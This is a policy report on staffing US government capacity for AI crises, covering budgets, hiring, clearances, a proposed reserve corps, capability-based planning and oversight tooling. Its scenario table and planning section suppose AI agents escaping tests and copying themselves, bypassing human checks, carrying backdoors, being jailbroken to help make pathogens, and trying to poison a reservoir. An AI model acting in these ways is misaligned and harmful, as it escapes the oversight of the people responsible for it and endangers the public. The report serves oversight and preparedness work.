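The first row roughly matches CAISI's size in late 2025. The assumed $210,000 for other costs is the weakest part of the estimate, because the amount of computing needed to test a frontier model varies enormously. An agency that had to rent computers could afford far fewer people than one that tested models on the developers' machines.

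The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the expertise needed in a crisis into eight types. With a budget of $10 million, CAISI could afford about three people of each type at government pay, so one resignation would remove a third of its knowledge in a field. With $20 million, it could afford six. With $100 million, the main difficulty would be finding 250 qualified people, since frontier developers employ only hundreds of researchers on safety and security.

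Matching industry pay would cut the number of staff an agency can afford by almost half. The agency would do better to pay market rates to a few people it can't replace and normal rates to the rest, although lower-paid colleagues may resent it.

### Hiring time, clearances and conflicts of interest

Even the faster American hiring procedures usually take three to six months. An agency that had started looking for an expert on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, could have expected the person to start between late October and late January.

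Part of the delay comes from recruiters who don't know the field. Many are overworked and can't easily judge AI researchers, especially those without advanced degrees. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI, talent, transparency, and flexibility* reports that the government explicitly sought AI skills in fewer than 3 percent of the more than 56,000 technical job listings it has posted since 2016.

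Security clearances make hiring take even longer. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually takes nearly a year or more. Agencies don't always accept one another's clearances promptly, so someone who already has one may still wait weeks or months after changing jobs. Some agencies also reject almost anyone who has used drugs, while others ignore drug use from several years ago.

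Only American citizens can get a security clearance. Most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Some have become citizens, but the rule still excludes many of the best candidates. Agencies could give non-citizens more of the unclassified work, such as designing tests from published science.

Conflict-of-interest rules are hardest on people from AI companies, who often receive much of their pay in shares. Federal employees generally may not work on a matter that affects their finances. The potential conflict begins when someone receives shares, even if they cannot sell them for years. Few people would give up their shares for a few weeks of public service.

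The government can make it easier for company experts to serve by appointing them as "special government employees" for up to 130 days a year. They can keep their company salary and face somewhat looser rules. But unless they get a waiver, criminal law still bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. An OpenAI engineer without a waiver might therefore be able to help with almost any AI emergency but not with one at OpenAI, where the engineer's knowledge would be most useful.

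The rules can also restrict people after they return to their old jobs. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on in office. MIT's lawyers interpret this so cautiously that they tell returning staff not to work on the same matter at all.

### Seven crises and a reserve of experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tested its ideas on seven imagined crises that it considers plausible within two to five years. For each, it lists the AI expertise the government would need in addition to the usual doctors, police and engineers.

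| Crisis | AI expertise needed |
|---|---|
| A public model works out secret details of American satellite coverage | Model testing, safety research, engineering, data forensics |
| A military warning system issues false alerts and bypasses human checks | Model testing, safety research, engineering, data forensics, multi-agent behaviour, defence against attacks on models |
| A foreign state activates a hidden backdoor in an AI system that protects the power grid | The same six types |
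| An American cyber-espionage agent escapes during a test and copies itself | Model testing, safety research, engineering, multi-agent behaviour |
| Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design | Model testing, defence against attacks on models |
| An attacker jailbreaks a model and uses it to make and release a new pathogen | Model testing, safety research, data forensics, defence against attacks on models, risk governance |
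| A drug-discovery agent designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir | Model testing, safety research, multi-agent behaviour |

In the power-grid case, operators suspect that the system is ignoring certain attacks, but switching it off would leave the grid with weaker, separate defences. While the grid kept running, experts called in by the government would have to search the model for the backdoor, check other infrastructure for the same fault and design a way for people to override the system.

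Model testing appears in all seven cases and safety research in six, so a government that can hire only a few people might start with those two skills. Security for AI applications, the eighth type of expertise, appears in none, although it covers jailbreaks and one of the crises starts with a jailbreak. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was also about a jailbreak, so an agency that recruited strictly from these lists could miss a skill it has already needed.

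The think tank chose crises in which outside AI experts could make a substantial difference, so its list can't show how often a government would need them. The list is stronger evidence that existing hiring routes would be too slow or too narrow.

It doesn't match a hiring route to each crisis, but recommends three existing ones in general:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and non-profits can lend staff to an agency and share the cost. Companies can't take part, and a lender can recall its employee at any time.
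- An agency can appoint an expert or consultant from anywhere, including a company, but not to do work that its regular employees already do.
- Under a category of appointments called Schedule A, an agency can fill a critical need for up to 60 days a year. This could take only days or weeks, but the government must pay the whole salary.

Its most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Members would keep their normal jobs, get security clearances in advance and train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. In an emergency, the government could call them up as special government employees. The Energy Department, Homeland Security, NIST or the White House could run the corps. Several researchers at frontier developers said they would be less willing to join if Homeland Security ran it, because of the department's bureaucracy and other work.

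A reserve would cost much less than permanent staff. A new Top Secret clearance starts at a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost about $1 million. Paying them for ten days of training a year at about $750 a day, the top federal rate, would cost $1.5 million a year. Travel, the office that ran the corps and pay during emergencies would cost extra. At the earlier assumption of $400,000 each, 200 permanent specialists would cost $80 million a year.

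Reservists could not replace permanent staff, because someone has to test models between emergencies and notice when a new emergency begins. Companies might also resist lending their best security staff during a crisis that threatened their own systems. Mahmood proposes a similar part-time reserve, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon. Starting there would suit the armed forces but leave civilian agencies competing for the remaining specialists.

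### Planning from capabilities

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. The paper cites Britain, which had influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 and prepared for it, but was poorly prepared for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

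One proposal is to ask what a government would have to be able to do across many different crises, as the armed forces and disaster agencies already do when they plan. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency order the computers shut down. They can do this without estimating how likely the event is.

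The method has three steps. Planners first build a varied set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues used four groups of scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each group they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes it harder for one familiar danger to dominate the list, as terrorism did in the 2000s, when 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios involved it.

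Next, planners list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each one, they ask whether a scenario requires it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also use three-point scales to score how much it would help and how much harm it would do.

In the last step, a government chooses a rule for setting priorities. A cautious rule might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing severe harm. Another might count only those that could change the course of a crisis. Because the scores are already in the table, officials can compare the two rules without redoing the scoring.

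Good coordination helps in most crises, but governments also need people who can stop a deployed AI model. In the pilot, which covered 13 of 65 capabilities, mobilising government institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries placed near the top under most ranking rules. When the researchers counted only decisive capabilities, however, containing deployed models came first, qualifying in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent.

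The pilot also suggests that governments can improvise more in biological and cyber emergencies, where they already have institutions, than after a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were useful and irreplaceable. If that is right, a government that builds half of them may get much less than half the benefit.

These results are weak evidence for any particular ranking. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, at most twice each, and say they hold the rankings lightly. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios just once would take 1,820 assessments. The method also leaves out how many people a capability needs and what it costs, so a government would still have to decide which staff would "contain a deployed model", under what legal power, and whom they would call. But governments need no further study to follow the researchers' first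 recommendation, which is to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which contacts at companies and allied governments would answer.

### Pipeline security and chip export controls

The United States has tried to oversee a vital private industry with hardly any staff. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of more than 2.7 million miles of pipelines. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that the TSA's pipeline branch had 14 staff in 2012 and 2013, one in 2014 and six in 2018. The branch relied on voluntary guidelines, although the law let the TSA issue binding security orders.

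On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel. They got into its network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and petrol stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity, citing the pandemic and an office move.

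The TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity order for pipelines about three weeks after the attack and a more detailed one in July. By mid-2021 it counted 34 pipeline-security positions, though this may include jobs that the earlier figures left out. Operators complained that some of the detailed requirements did not suit pipeline equipment, and in July 2022 the TSA rewrote them to set goals and let companies choose the methods. If the TSA had employed more experts before the attack, it might have avoided a year of arguing with operators over unsuitable rules. It might also have pressed Colonial harder to accept a review, and a competent reviewer could well have found the old account.

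Chip export controls are another example of broad legal authority with few people to enforce it. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have sent them through other countries. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, CNAS, 2025) reported that the department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its central estimate was that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

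If one inspection takes two working days, including travel and paperwork, an officer can carry out about 110 a year. A data centre may hold thousands of export-controlled chips, and its owner can move them after the inspector leaves. Congress raised the budget of the bureau that enforces export controls by 23 percent, from $191 million in 2024 to $235 million for fiscal 2026. The bureau also controls many other goods, so only part of that money pays for finding smuggled chips.

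More inspectors would probably catch more smugglers, but nobody knows how many more chips they would stop. Technology may do some of the work better than people. For example, chips that could confirm their own location would reduce the need for site visits, although someone would still have to investigate if one appeared in the wrong country.

### Who should do the work

A government can employ its own experts, borrow them or pay someone else to do the work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that he wanted talented people to join CAISI for "tours of duty", temporary jobs after which they would return to industry. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, hires people for government technology jobs on these terms. It plans to hire groups of 1,000 for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. This suggests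 that many ordinary engineers are willing to try government work, but it doesn't show that leading AI researchers are.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Speed in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Remember past cases and can make decisions for the government | Pay limits, and skills that may go out of date | Immediate |
| Tours of duty | Recent experience at the companies | May favour a past or future employer | Three to six months, unless cleared in advance |
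| National laboratories | Cleared staff, powerful computers and weapons expertise | Other duties, and their own shortage of AI experts | Fast if an agreement exists |
| Contractors | Specialists for a limited task | Can't make the government's decisions | Weeks to two months under an existing contract |
| Licensed auditors | Regular access to a company at its own expense | Depend on the company for income | Fast if they already work there |

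The national laboratories are the best place to test for nuclear and some chemical risks, because few private experts are allowed to see the classified information involved. Contractors suit jobs such as building a test or searching logs. But a new federal contract can take up to two years to put in place, so an agency has to sign one before a crisis and then order work as needed.

Licensed auditors, like those in the draft Great American AI Act, could examine far more of a company's daily work than CAISI could. They would be well suited to routine checks, such as whether a developer limits access to its weights. But a government would want its own staff to repeat the most important tests in a dispute that might end in a recall.

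Every arrangement still requires some permanent staff. Federal policy requires an agency to have enough expertise of its own to judge a contractor's work and consider alternatives. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory's findings or an auditor's report. With $20 million a year, CAISI could sensibly use permanent staff for evaluation and incident response, bring in biologists and hackers on tours of duty, and leave routine audits to licensed firms if Congress creates them.

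### Private competence and state control

A government that relies on a company's experts gets better work than it could do alone, but it loses some control over that work. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) examines this problem in the American development of autonomous weapons. A company may make less effort than the government wants, or develop and sell something the government doesn't want. Close supervision can prevent this, but it may slow the experts down and take away the independence that made them useful.

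Johansen and Kruck distinguish four approaches a state can take: building its own capacity to replace the companies, building capacity with them, encouraging voluntary standards, or imposing binding rules. Fast technical change favours leaving companies free because officials can't keep up, while rivalry with other states favours control. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect governments to choose strict rules and enforce them.

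Both pressures were strong in 2026, but American policy only partly followed this pattern. The Commerce Department forced a model offline in June, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord in September. The year better fits the broader argument that governments keep changing their approach because each approach leaves them dissatisfied with either the companies' performance or their own control.

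The trade-off between state control and technical competence may be less severe for oversight than for weapons development. A government doesn't have to build a frontier model to check one, just as a bank inspector doesn't have to run a bank. Skilled officials can also use milder controls, because an agency that knows which ability is dangerous can order a company to restrict it. An agency that doesn't know may have to choose between trusting the company and banning the whole model. Hiring experts can give the state more control without making the companies less competent.

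### Using AI to do more with fewer people

AI tools could reduce the staff needed for some of this work. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) suggests that NIST could use them to test new models quickly and the Commerce Department to monitor compliance with export controls. METR, for example, has already used AI agents to read the Hugging Face records.

Suppose investigators have 1,000 records and need half an hour to read each one, or 500 hours in total. If an AI tool marks 100 as suspicious, staff could read those and a random 100 of the rest in 100 hours. If they found nothing wrong in the random sample, they could be about 95 percent confident that the tool had missed problems in no more than 3 percent of the 900 unmarked records. That could still be up to 27 records, and one of them might show how an attack began. Investigators have to decide how many missed records they can accept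 in return for saving 400 hours.

An agency also needs staff who can choose and check its AI tools. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists a shortage of skilled workers among the causes of slow adoption, so the agencies that most need help from AI may be the least able to use it. Vaintrob warns that an agency that waits until a crisis to adopt AI may have little time for testing or security.

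The best tools come from the companies that governments want to oversee. Vaintrob argues that depending on these companies could weaken oversight, especially if only a few suppliers remain. A developer could raise its prices or withdraw its model during a dispute. If the tool ran on the developer's computers, the developer might also learn from the inspectors' questions what they were looking for. A model that helps test its successor may share its blind spots, even if nobody intended it.

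An agency could reduce these risks by using models from at least two competing companies and running an open-weight model on its own computers for the most sensitive work. UK AISI's estimate for hacking suggests that the open-weight model would be four to seven months behind the closed models the agency is inspecting. It may still be good enough for sorting records or checking paperwork. But to judge a new model's most dangerous abilities, the agency would still need experts who don't depend on the developer's tools.
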